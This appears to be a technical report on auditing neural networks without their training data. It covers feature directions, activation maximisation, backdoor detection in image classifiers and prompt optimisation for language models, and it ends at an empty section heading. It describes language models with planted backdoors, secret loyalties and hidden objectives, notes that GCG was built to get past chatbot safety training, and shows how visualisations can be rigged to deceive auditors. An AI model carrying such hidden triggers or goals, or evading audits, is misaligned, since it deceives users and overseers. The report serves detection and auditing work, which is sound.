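# Auditing a neural network's learned concepts without its training data

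## What an auditor holds and what the missing data would have done

An audit of a neural network examines a trained model for properties that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. In most standard techniques, the auditor feeds known inputs to the network, records the intermediate numbers it computes, and looks for patterns in them. The best inputs are the examples the network learned from, but auditors often cannot get them because many developers release a model's weights without its training data. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they determine what the network computes. Data-free methods try to find out what a network has learned without any real example from its training distribution, the population of inputs from which the developer drew the training examples.

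Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the model's weights on the public repository Hugging Face in early November 2026. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and inspect every weight. Less is public about the training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the first long pass over text, and mentions reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in "hundreds of downstream domains". For Kimi K3 itself, NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, however, reports that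 Moonshot published its method of collecting the data, but not the datasets.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. An outsider can test whether the model writes working exploits, but has to take the company's word for which documents it removed and what else it left in.

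Some developers publish everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six language models released with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints saved during training and 17 code repositories. Others often publish the data for fine-tuning (further training that shapes an existing model for a role) but withhold the much larger pretraining data, as Blankvoort (2026) points out in *Assessing data transparency*. K3 is near the closed end of this range. Tech Policy Press' *Open washing is everywhere in AI four criteria cut through it*, published before the K3 weights, describes K3 as a model one can download and run "but never fully study or reconstruct". Reconstruction does look out of reach, but how much study remains possible depends on what the missing data would have contributed.

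### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network changes the list in turn, and the last layer converts it into a prediction of the next token. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one token or, in many image classifiers, for one whole picture. It is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, usually thousands.

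A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being French or the speaker being angry. Sometimes a single entry in the activation, a neuron, rises and falls with the property. Other times the property corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern spread over many entries. To measure such a feature, an auditor calculates how far the activation points in that direction. Suppose an activation has only two entries, (3, 1), and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the feature is strongly present. For another token with activation (−1, 0.5), the sum is −0.2, so the feature is more or less absent. Auditors often divide the sum by the activation's length to get the cosine similarity, a score between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on that length.

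An auditor can find a direction by subtracting one activation from another. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the difference between the activations for a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words, and used it as a probe for harmful content. An auditor can also use a direction to remove a feature from an activation. If **u** is the direction, with length 1, and **a** is the activation, then **a** − (**a** · **u**)**u** is the same activation with that feature removed. In the example above, (3, 1) becomes (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero. If removing the feature changes the model's behaviour, the network was using the direction, and the match was more than a coincidence. Other tools produce many directions at once, such as the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.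 None of these methods names the features it finds. "Concept" here means a feature that a person can name, and naming one requires examples.

### Four jobs of training data

The most basic use of training data is to activate the model's features. An auditor cannot see a direction if no input pushes an activation along it. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a poisoned language model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The method separated the prompts containing the string from the rest when the mix included 313 of them, but failed when it included 10. The model's training data contains the string, but a general collection of public text almost certainly does not. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts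 in activations. When the share of positive examples fell from one half to 1%, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, dropped from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for principal component analysis.

An auditor usually names a direction by reading the inputs that score highest on it, so the choice of inputs limits how good the name can be. In the same poisoned model, the probe built from cheerful words and curse words separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but it could not cleanly separate prompts with the secret string from prompts without it. An auditor who had only ordinary harmful and benign prompts would find a real concept, "harmful request", and have no reason to suspect that a second property needed a name.

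An auditor also needs data to know what is normal, because a score of 0.4 on some direction means little without the scores of ordinary inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan get their ranges from WildChat and UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. They record the lowest and highest similarity seen so far on each direction and flag any input that falls outside that range. More conversations mean fewer false alarms. If *n* inputs come from the same source in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new maximum is at most about 1/*n*, and likewise for a new minimum. With *t* directions to watch, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*, so keeping that bound at 1% for a thousand directions takes 200,000 conversations. The argument also assumes that the public conversations resemble those the model will receive in use, which is a substantial assumption for a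 model deployed in, say, a bank.

Finally, training data lets an auditor check the result. Zhong and Raghunathan inferred from the weights of three instruction-tuned models what their fine-tuning had emphasised. For OLMo, whose fine-tuning data is public, they could look for the relevant material in the data. Nobody outside Meta can do this for Llama 3.1. Checking the data can matter more than any analysis of the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a covert loyalty to a politician. Searching the training data turned up poisoned examples even where they were rare, while audits that only queried the model mostly failed.

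Even when training data is published, nobody can normally confirm that the released model came from that data and nothing else, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and different chips add in different orders. A faithful rerun of the training therefore produces slightly different weights, and that difference could mask the effect of a handful of undisclosed examples, enough to plant a backdoor. For their own model, Open-1B, they fixed the order of every operation so that an outsider can replay any single training step and compare the result bit for bit. An auditor of K3.1 Pro doesn't have even the declared data needed for such a replay.

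### What can stand in for the data

Seven kinds of substitute recur in the literature. They differ in which of the four jobs they can take over.

| Substitute | Makes features active | Gives examples to name them by | Shows what is normal | Checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised inputs, adjusted step by step until a chosen part of the network responds | Yes, by design | Partly; often hard to read | No | Only whether the model responds as predicted |
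| Reconstructed training examples | Yes, for whatever the auditor recovers | Yes, if legible | Poorly; a skewed sample | Yes, for those examples |
| The model's own output | Yes, for what it produces readily | Yes | Yes, for ordinary use | Weakly; the evidence is circular |
| Unrelated public text | Yes, for common features | Yes | Yes, if it resembles real use | No |
| Noise | Yes, but indiscriminately | No | Partly, by comparing responses | No |
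| Synthetic activations, sampled or optimised inside the network with no real input behind them | Yes, from that layer onward | No | Partly | Only whether later layers respond as predicted |
| Weights alone | No; directions come from the weights themselves | Rarely | Only with another model to compare | No |

The last column is weaker than the others. An auditor who suspects that a phrase unlocks a behaviour can test this by typing the phrase, but the test doesn't show how the model learned the behaviour. Only recovered training examples give evidence of that, and the evidence is limited to what the auditor managed to recover.

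Public text can do better than its row suggests if the auditor chooses it well, although the evidence needs careful reading. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searched for public documents that would move a model's earlier version towards its fine-tuned version if used as training data. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model sorted news stories into four categories. A fresh model trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages, labelled by the fine-tuned model, reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On a task with fourteen categories, accuracy was 60% with selected passages, 40% with random ones and 88% with the real data.

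The selected passages reproduced part of the missing data's effect without necessarily resembling that data. When Morris and colleagues selected text to imitate the fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the new model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 3.31 with random documents to 2.30 with the selected ones, close to the 2.01 from real data. Yet their measure of distance between the selected and true documents barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. An auditor could reasonably use such text to activate features, but not as a record of what the developer trained on.

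### What the auditor has access to

Between its launch on 23 October 2026 and the release of its weights, K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's apps and API. An auditor with only that access can ask questions, collect the answers and train a copy on them, but can't see the model's activations. Downloading the weights gives the auditor white-box access, which means they can read the weights and activations as well as the outputs. They can then measure directions, optimise inputs against a chosen neuron, feed in noise or analyse the weights without running the model.

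A base model, the earlier model that the developer fine-tuned to make the audited one, helps a great deal because the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their backdoor detector with and without this subtraction. With the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and near-random on others, and they used the difference between the two models for their main experiments. Even a single developer may provide base models for some releases and not others. For the older Kimi K2.5, European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* records no base-model weights. For K3.1 Pro, an auditor can at least compare with K3, since both sets of weights are public. But anything K3 had already learned, good or bad, is probably in both models and largely cancels out in the comparison.

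Public text is available to practically everyone, but the label "data-free" tends to make it unclear whether a method relies on it. Zhong and Raghunathan call their approach data-free, and it does avoid the fine-tuning data, but it uses a base model to find directions and public conversations to learn their normal ranges. Morris and colleagues also assume that none of the true data is known, but they need the base model, a large public corpus and knowledge of the training procedure, including the number of steps. Other methods work from a single set of weights and random noise. In this report, "data-free" means only that a method uses no real examples from the training distribution. It may still need other models, public text or details of the training procedure.

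### Concept, hidden behaviour, backdoor, hidden objective

Suppose an assistant secretly favours Norvane, a fictional cloud provider. That description could refer to several different findings, which need different evidence.

The network may have a direction that responds to mentions of Norvane. This concept is not suspicious in itself, since any model trained on enough business news will probably have it. An auditor can find it with public articles about the company, but finding it shows only that the model detects when a text is about Norvane, not what the model does with that information.

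The assistant has a hidden behaviour if it recommends Norvane over cheaper and better rivals without users having been told, and doesn't admit it when asked. To detect this, the auditor needs a baseline, because a fair adviser would also recommend Norvane sometimes. The auditor also has to think of asking about cloud providers, which are only one of many possible domains. Donaghy and colleagues observe that some preferences are hard or even impossible to detect until someone analyses the particular domain.

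A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a pattern or a situation. For example, the assistant might give fair advice unless the user's prompt includes a certain procurement code. An auditor could then ask ten thousand ordinary questions about cloud providers without detecting the backdoor. The missing training data would have been the natural place to find the code.

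A hidden objective is a broader claim, because it is an undisclosed goal that explains the model's behaviour across different situations, including ones it was not trained on. Suppose the developer trained the assistant only to slant product recommendations, but it also plays down a news report about a Norvane data breach and, when asked to write software, quietly stores the user's files with Norvane. Then "it promotes Norvane's interests" explains more than "it gives slanted recommendations". The categories can overlap, since a goal may be active only after a trigger. Researchers test auditing methods on planted-behaviour models, which they train to have a known hidden behaviour. The models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) range from ones that promote themselves in everyday replies to ones with secret loyalties that may surface only in specific contexts.

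An auditor may also want to know whether the assistant was meant to favour Norvane. Someone might have paid for it, or the company's marketing might have filled the web pages that the developer collected. The assistant could behave identically in either case, in every test the auditor runs. With the training data, the auditor might find evidence of intent, such as a batch of near-identical conversations that all end in the same recommendation. No substitute in the table reliably supplies that kind of evidence.

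## Synthesising images that excite a neuron

An auditor who has no training images can make images instead. Activation maximisation gradually changes a random picture until a chosen part of the network responds strongly. Researchers call the result a feature visualisation and treat it as a clue to what that part represents. In its basic form, the method needs only the network's weights. It suits image classifiers best because it relies on small changes to the input, which pixels allow and words don't.

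Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and the basic procedure has hardly changed since:

1. Freeze the weights, so that only the image can change.
2. Choose a unit. This may be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the picture) or the output for one class, such as "cat".
3. Fill an image with random noise.
4. Run the network and calculate the gradient. For every pixel, this gives how fast the unit's activation would rise if the pixel became brighter.
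5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, usually a few hundred times.

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and changes the weights, and this procedure does the reverse, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) points out. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes step 5 as x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where x is the image, a is the activation and η is the step size. If the gradient at some pixel is 3 and η is 0.1, a pixel value of 0.2 becomes 0.5. The procedure normally ends at a local maximum, an image whose activation no small change can increase, and starting from a different noise image may lead to a different maximum.

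Most versions also subtract a penalty, as in the formula that *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

x* is the image for which the bracket is largest, R(x) measures how far the image departs from what the auditor considers natural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If a unit has a single input and a(x) = 3x, its activation increases with x without limit. With R(x) = x² and λ = 1, the bracket is largest at x = 1.5, beyond which the penalty grows faster than the activation.

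### Why the plain result looks like noise

Without a penalty, the result is usually coloured static that nevertheless produces a very high activation, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose these run from 0 to 1 and the gradient for each is either 0.01 or −0.01, in an irregular pattern. If the auditor moves every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, a person can hardly see the change, but the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. A real object has large areas of similar colour, where the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so static raises the activation much more easily. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that classifiers can assign such unrecognisable pictures to familiar classes with high confidence.

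The first remedy was to add penalties. In 2014, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to large image classifiers and penalised large pixel values. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes smoothing the picture by penalising total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

Jitter is another way to reduce the static. Before each step, the auditor shifts the image by a few pixels in a random direction, and often rotates or rescales it too. A fine checkerboard that raises the activation in one position may lower it when shifted one pixel to the left, so its gains cancel out over many steps. A stripe ten pixels wide still raises the activation after a small shift, so it stays in the image.

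A frequency parameterisation describes the picture as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, and the gradient changes the waves instead of the pixels. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scaled the waves in roughly this proportion in their 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, so that each step changes large shapes more than fine detail. A later version called MACO, which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses, fixes the strength of every wave, so the gradient changes only their positions.

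These repairs improve the texture of a picture more than its composition. A visualisation of a "dog" unit may have convincing fur with eyes and snouts scattered all over it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still describes current results as often unrecognisable, with repetitive patterns and artefacts. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that every hand-made penalty also brings in an assumption from outside the network. For example, an auditor who penalises fine detail will have trouble finding a unit that responds to it.

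### Letting a generator draw the picture

A generative prior is an image generator, trained on other data, that keeps the synthesised pictures realistic. The auditor no longer adjusts pixels. If the generator G turns a list of numbers z into an image G(z), the auditor climbs on z to maximise a(G(z)), and every candidate is something the generator can draw. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2016, and recent work uses diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps under the guidance of a text prompt. This repairs the composition, and a dog now has one head. (Some methods leave out the image and optimise activations directly, which a later section covers.)

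However, the picture may show what the generator learned instead of what the classifier learned. Suppose a unit responds only to black and yellow stripes. A generator trained on photographs might draw a bee on a flower, and the auditor would name the unit "bee", even though the generator added the wings and the flower. The auditor could catch the mistake by editing the picture, for instance by painting the stripes on a mug, and measuring the activation again. A mistake is harder to notice when the generator can't draw what the unit responds to, because the search will then return the nearest thing it can draw.

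*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) provides figures that help separate the two contributions. A language model fills gaps in a sentence, the generator Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the gradient from the classifier changes which words the language model picks. The tests covered 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 pictures drawn for each class. For 15 classes, the important features belonged to the object itself, and an average of 87.9 of the 100 pictures activated the target class, compared with 86.4 when the prompt contained only the class name. For the other 15, where the classifier relied on incidental features such as background, the averages were 63.0 with the optimised prompts and 43.1 with the class name alone. A convincing picture of the right object is therefore weak evidence about the classifier, since the generator could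 have drawn it from the name alone. The gain on the second group is more informative. For "dog sled", the five most important features in one classifier did not include a sled.

Carnemolla and colleagues also checked for bias from the generator by starting the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The method still recovered features of the right class, so a bad starting point needn't ruin the search, but this doesn't test features absent from the generator's training data. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, prompts also lose information because a few words can't specify everything in an image. This loss is mild for a classifier's named outputs and presumably worse for inner units, which have no names.

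### ProDG: concepts without training images

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) apply a generator to a classifier's inner channels in *ProDG*. One visual feature is usually spread over many channels, so they first look for a rotation of the activations that gives each feature its own channel. They measure success by purity, which is a channel's strongest activation in the image divided by the length of the full activation vector at the same location. If that vector is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the second channel's purity is 4/5, or 0.8. Rotating it to (0, 5) raises the purity to 1.

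The method generates images with FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model. It starts with one image for each class name and assigns every channel the name whose image gives it the highest purity. For 15,000 rounds, it then alternates between improving the rotation and improving the prompts, holding the other fixed each time. One extra term keeps each prompt close to its original class name, and another keeps two images for the same channel from looking alike. The method uses no real images at any stage, but it needs the class names and a generator trained on a large number of photographs.

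The last layer of the classifier can undo a rotation exactly, so the predictions don't change. Borycki and colleagues confirm this for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Both before and after the rotation, it scores 80.8% on ImageNet, 78.7% on the bird collection CUB-200-2011 and 87.4% on Stanford Dogs. Because the algebra guarantees equal accuracy, this result is not evidence that the pictures are right. They measured the pictures' diversity with a perceptual distance, which is 0 for identical pictures, and got values between 0.61 and 0.64 on ImageNet. They also show example pictures for Stanford Cars.

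The user study is more relevant to an auditor. Participants had to choose the explanation that matched an input image. On ImageNet, they were right 73% of the time with ProDG's pictures, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, which both take their examples from real images. Accuracy was lower on the birds, whose species look much alike. Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the classifier's decision. ProDG came first by a small margin, with an average rank of 1.85, against 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. The study used only three examples from each collection, so the comparison is rough.

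Generated pictures can evidently compete with crops from real photographs on ordinary classes, but hidden behaviour may be harder to find with them. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the search may fail when a concept lies outside what the generator has learned, and they recommend a specialised generator for specialised domains. An auditor looking for a backdoor rarely knows which domain to choose. The pull towards class names probably makes backdoors even harder to find, since a trigger needn't resemble any class. Borycki and colleagues tested the method only on ordinary classifiers.

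### A second cause stays out of sight

Even a perfect search can miss a feature that excites the unit, and no prior fixes this. Take a unit with activation a(x) = max(3x₁, 2x₂), where x₁ measures how much fur is in the picture and x₂ how much of a certain logo. If the auditor constrains the image to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the activation reaches its maximum of 3 at (1, 0). The visualisation therefore shows fur and no logo, even though the logo alone can produce an activation of 2.

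At (0, 1) there is no fur, yet the unit still fires at 2, two thirds of its maximum. If the next layer's threshold is 1.5, the logo alone is enough to exceed it. The picture doesn't show this, and a unit with a(x) = 3x₁, which ignores the logo, produces the same picture.

Repeating the search from random starting points can help, because (0, 1) is a local maximum and half of all random starting directions in this example lead to it. But a common practice is to keep only the highest-scoring picture, which would discard this one because it scores 2 and others score 3. In a network with thousands of inputs, the share of starting points that lead to a rare second cause may also be tiny.

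Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) encountered the same difficulty with a different method in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Instead of following gradients, their agent, built on a language model, forms a hypothesis about what a classifier relies on, has a text-to-image model draw pictures with and without that attribute, and compares the scores. It can also consult a fixed set of real images, so it is not fully data-free. Li and colleagues built five classifiers that needed two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and five for which either was enough. The agent identified both attributes in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. They suspect that it stopped looking once it had found one attribute that was enough.

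### Do the pictures reflect normal behaviour?

A visualisation is useful to an auditor only if it reflects how the network handles ordinary images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) challenged the assumption that visualisations do this, using a demonstration, a measurement and a proof.

"Don't trust your eyes: on the (un)reliability of feature visualizations" (Geirhos et al., 2023) shows that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while the network still works normally. This is possible because synthesised images differ from photographs, and a network can respond differently to each. In one classifier, the researchers replaced the last layer's visualisations with images they chose, including the Mona Lisa, and accuracy on ImageNet went from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, they made all 512 units of a layer produce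 nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy. They consider such deception unlikely in most settings, but an auditor often receives the weights from the party with a motive to deceive. They conclude that a third party can't rely on these visualisations for an audit. Their deceptions target one fixed visualisation method, so an auditor who tries several may do better.

Geirhos and colleagues made the measurement on Inception-V1, an image classifier that nobody had tampered with. They made a visualisation for each class output, fed it back into the network, and compared its activations at every layer with those from photographs. They used a rank correlation, which is high when two inputs excite the same units most. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored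 roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, the activations from a cat visualisation were no more similar to those from cat photographs than the activations from pizza photographs were.

Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its colours and edges. The low scores in the middle layers are more concerning because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects. However, the test covered only one network and one visualisation method, which used no generative prior. An auditor can repeat the check on another classifier with public photographs of a few classes. A failure would be a good reason to distrust the visualisations, although a pass would not prove them faithful.

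The proof concerns how well someone could predict a unit's activation from its visualisations if the search worked perfectly. It treats the unit as a function f that maps an image, with every pixel between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, and must predict f(x) for a new image x. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no way of reading the visualisations guarantees a smaller error, even if the user knows that f is a neural network trained in the standard way, that it consists of flat pieces, or that it never falls when an input rises.

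A function with a single input shows why. Suppose f never decreases and rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. One such function stays near 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises steeply. Another rises steeply before x = 0.01 and then stays near 1. Their visualisations are identical because they have the same lowest and highest points, but at x = 0.5 one is close to 0 and the other is close to 1. A second theorem shows that the user can't even be sure whether f(x) is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Among the classes that Geirhos and colleagues list, the user can fully predict f only if it is constant or a straight line with a single input. If the user knows a small limit on how steeply f can change, they can tell whether f(x) is nearer the top or the bottom, but they still can't answer the other questions.

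The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that visualisations aren't guaranteed to be reliable, not that they usually mislead. It also assumes that the user has no information except the two extremes, whereas an auditor with white-box access can run the network on any image and record the result. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They also advise combining visualisations with real examples. An auditor without the training data lacks those examples, but public photographs can partly replace them.

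### Finding planted backdoors

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people can find a backdoor from synthesised images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 classifier to contain 12 backdoors, which they call trojans. Four are triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley that makes the classifier label any picture "bullfrog". Four are triggered by a style, such as a jaguar pattern over the whole picture, and four by an everyday object, such as a fork, which makes the classifier label a photograph "cicada". They then ran nine synthesis methods on the classifier. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per backdoor and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

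No single method helped people identify the triggers more than 50% of the time. Visualisations with a frequency parameterisation had no convincing success. Visualising inner neurons linked to the target class worked less well than visualising the class output itself, perhaps because many neurons together represent a trigger and most of them also respond to irrelevant things. The better methods included visualisations drawn by a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and patches made with an image generator. None of the nine methods enabled people to identify the style triggers.

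The test was also easier than an audit. The methods were given the class each backdoor led to, while an auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes. Participants chose from eight options that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. Having the data does not guarantee success either. When the researchers tested 16 other methods, which highlight the important parts of an image, on pictures that contained the patch triggers, most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

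A 2024 competition invited others to do better on the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the earlier record as 49% and reports that an entry by Yun and colleagues beat it. The organisers had also hidden four more backdoors, each triggered by an everyday object, and revealed only the class each trigger made the network predict. Entrants had to name the triggers without a list of options. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists how many each entry got right.

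| Entry | How it searches | What it uses besides the audited network | Triggers named, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains a generator to draw patches that cause the wrong label | An image generator, ordinary images and a clean network | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by their influence on a class, with no synthesised image | A model that links text to images, a word list and a clean network | 4 |
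| FEUD | Synthesises a patch, describes it in words and redraws it | A model that links text to images and a diffusion model | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Adjusts pixels, with jitter and a very weak penalty | Nothing | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Synthesises patches, then looks for photographs that excite similar units | A large collection of image patches | 1 |

These results are much better than the multiple-choice scores suggest, and they came from experts who could pursue their own hypotheses. Both entries with four correct answers compared the audited network with a clean one, which let them discard what any classifier would have learned about the class. Prototype Generation had no such comparison. As in the example of the fur and the logo, maximising the class output tended to hide subtle features such as triggers behind the stronger natural features of the class. Prototype Generation then changed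 the objective to reward variety among the pictures, but the natural features still dominated. For the trigger it missed, a potted plant, it guessed a Christmas tree. The competition's entries did not identify style triggers either.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, had already used clean networks to address the simpler question of whether a faulty network's visualisations look unusual. They compared 24 faulty classifiers with 12 clean ones, using a synthesised picture of how a layer responds to a given photograph. The pictures were unusual for all six classifiers with backdoors, but for only one of the four that had learned to use a class number printed in the corner. They looked normal for the three classifiers trained without images of one class and for the one trained on blurred faces. An unusual picture suggests a fault but doesn't reveal the trigger. The clean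 networks were also trained on the same data as most of the faulty ones, so an auditor who has only the weights couldn't use this procedure.

More recent tests tend to use a program to judge the result. Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers, each with a planted reliance on some attribute, and had a language model compare their agent's descriptions with those of simpler methods. For strong reliances, the language model chose the agent's description in about 60% of cases. The descriptions were less accurate when the reliance went against expectation, as with a classifier that recognised aprons better on men. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's assumptions, a bias much like that of a generative prior. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a later contest in which entrants had to identify triggers in time-series forecasting models rather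 than image classifiers.

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) address the problem of static in image classifiers with *DISTIL*. A search over pixels for a pattern that flips the label will often succeed on a clean network, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *DISTIL* uses a diffusion model to restrict the search to more plausible patterns, then automatically classifies the network as backdoored or clean. It can use clean images but doesn't need them. However, it needs a separate search for each pair of original and target labels. An auditor of an ImageNet classifier who didn't suspect any particular labels would face 999,000 such pairs.

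## Optimising prompts that excite a unit in a language model

An auditor can also try activation maximisation on a language model. The unit may be a neuron, a direction in activation space or the model's score for a particular next word. But tokens don't allow the small changes that the method makes to pixels, because "cat" can be replaced with "dog" but not gradually changed into it.

Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and gradient ascent can adjust the numbers in that vector. But the result can be hard to turn back into text. Suppose an embedding had only one entry, with "cat" at 1 and "dog" at 4, and the unit's activation peaked at 2.4. Neither token is at the peak, and the nearer one, "cat", may hardly activate the unit. Bäuerle and Wexler had this problem in 2018 with BERT, an early language model.

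Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to get past chatbots' safety training, uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to test. It represents each position in the prompt as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the token that is there and 0 for the rest. The gradient for an entry estimates how much the activation would change if that token took the position. The estimate is rough because a swap is a large change, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the best one. The resulting prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and word fragments, because readable text makes up a tiny share of all token sequences and the objective doesn't favour it.

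### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a preference for readable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), gives a prompt t the score

L(t) = a(t) − λS(t)

where a(t) is the activation, S(t) is the model's average surprise at the prompt, and λ is the fluency weight. The surprise at one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave the token after reading the ones before it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with probability 1/1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. The average over the prompt, also called its cross-entropy, is low for fluent text. Twelve-token stretches of the Pile, the public text collection that the Pythia models learned from, average 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues count anything below 6 as plausible text.

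The right λ varies from unit to unit, so EPO searches with several at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of twelve tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a token from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and measure their activation and surprise.
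5. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest score. One copy may win several places.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one, which helps the search escape from local maxima.

The resulting prompts range from readable ones that activate the unit moderately to gibberish that activates it strongly. The three prompts below come from EPO runs on one neuron in Pythia-12B.

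| Prompt | Activation | Surprise | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | **3.86** |
| "arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 | 8.13 | 1.60 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | **9.36** | 2.45 |

At λ = 0.1, fluency has little effect on the score, and "Longlowball" scores highest. At λ = 1, its surprise lowers its score by 7.68 points, and the readable prompt scores highest. The "arrows" prompt would not score highest at any λ, because its activation is too low for such an odd prompt.

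### Comparison with the strongest real examples

All three prompts suggest that the neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts for this neuron with the 64 passages that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a surprise of about 4, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the Pile passages did. EPO also found triggers that a search through real text would probably miss, such as the misspelling "exmaple" and the doubled phrase "i.e. for example".

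The search was unreliable, however. Over 60 runs with different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An auditor who ran it only once could have missed the pattern, because the neuron responds to many unrelated things at activations below 5. A neuron in layer 3 remained hard to interpret even though EPO found a prompt that activated it more than the strongest real example did.

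Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on 50 random directions at each of seven layers. It reached higher activations than a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, but when they allowed only prompts with a surprise below 6, the real text did slightly better. Much of EPO's advantage therefore comes from prompts unlike ordinary language. That could help an auditor find a planted trigger, which may be an odd string, but the auditor may learn little about a unit's normal role from its response to such a string.

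### ContextBench

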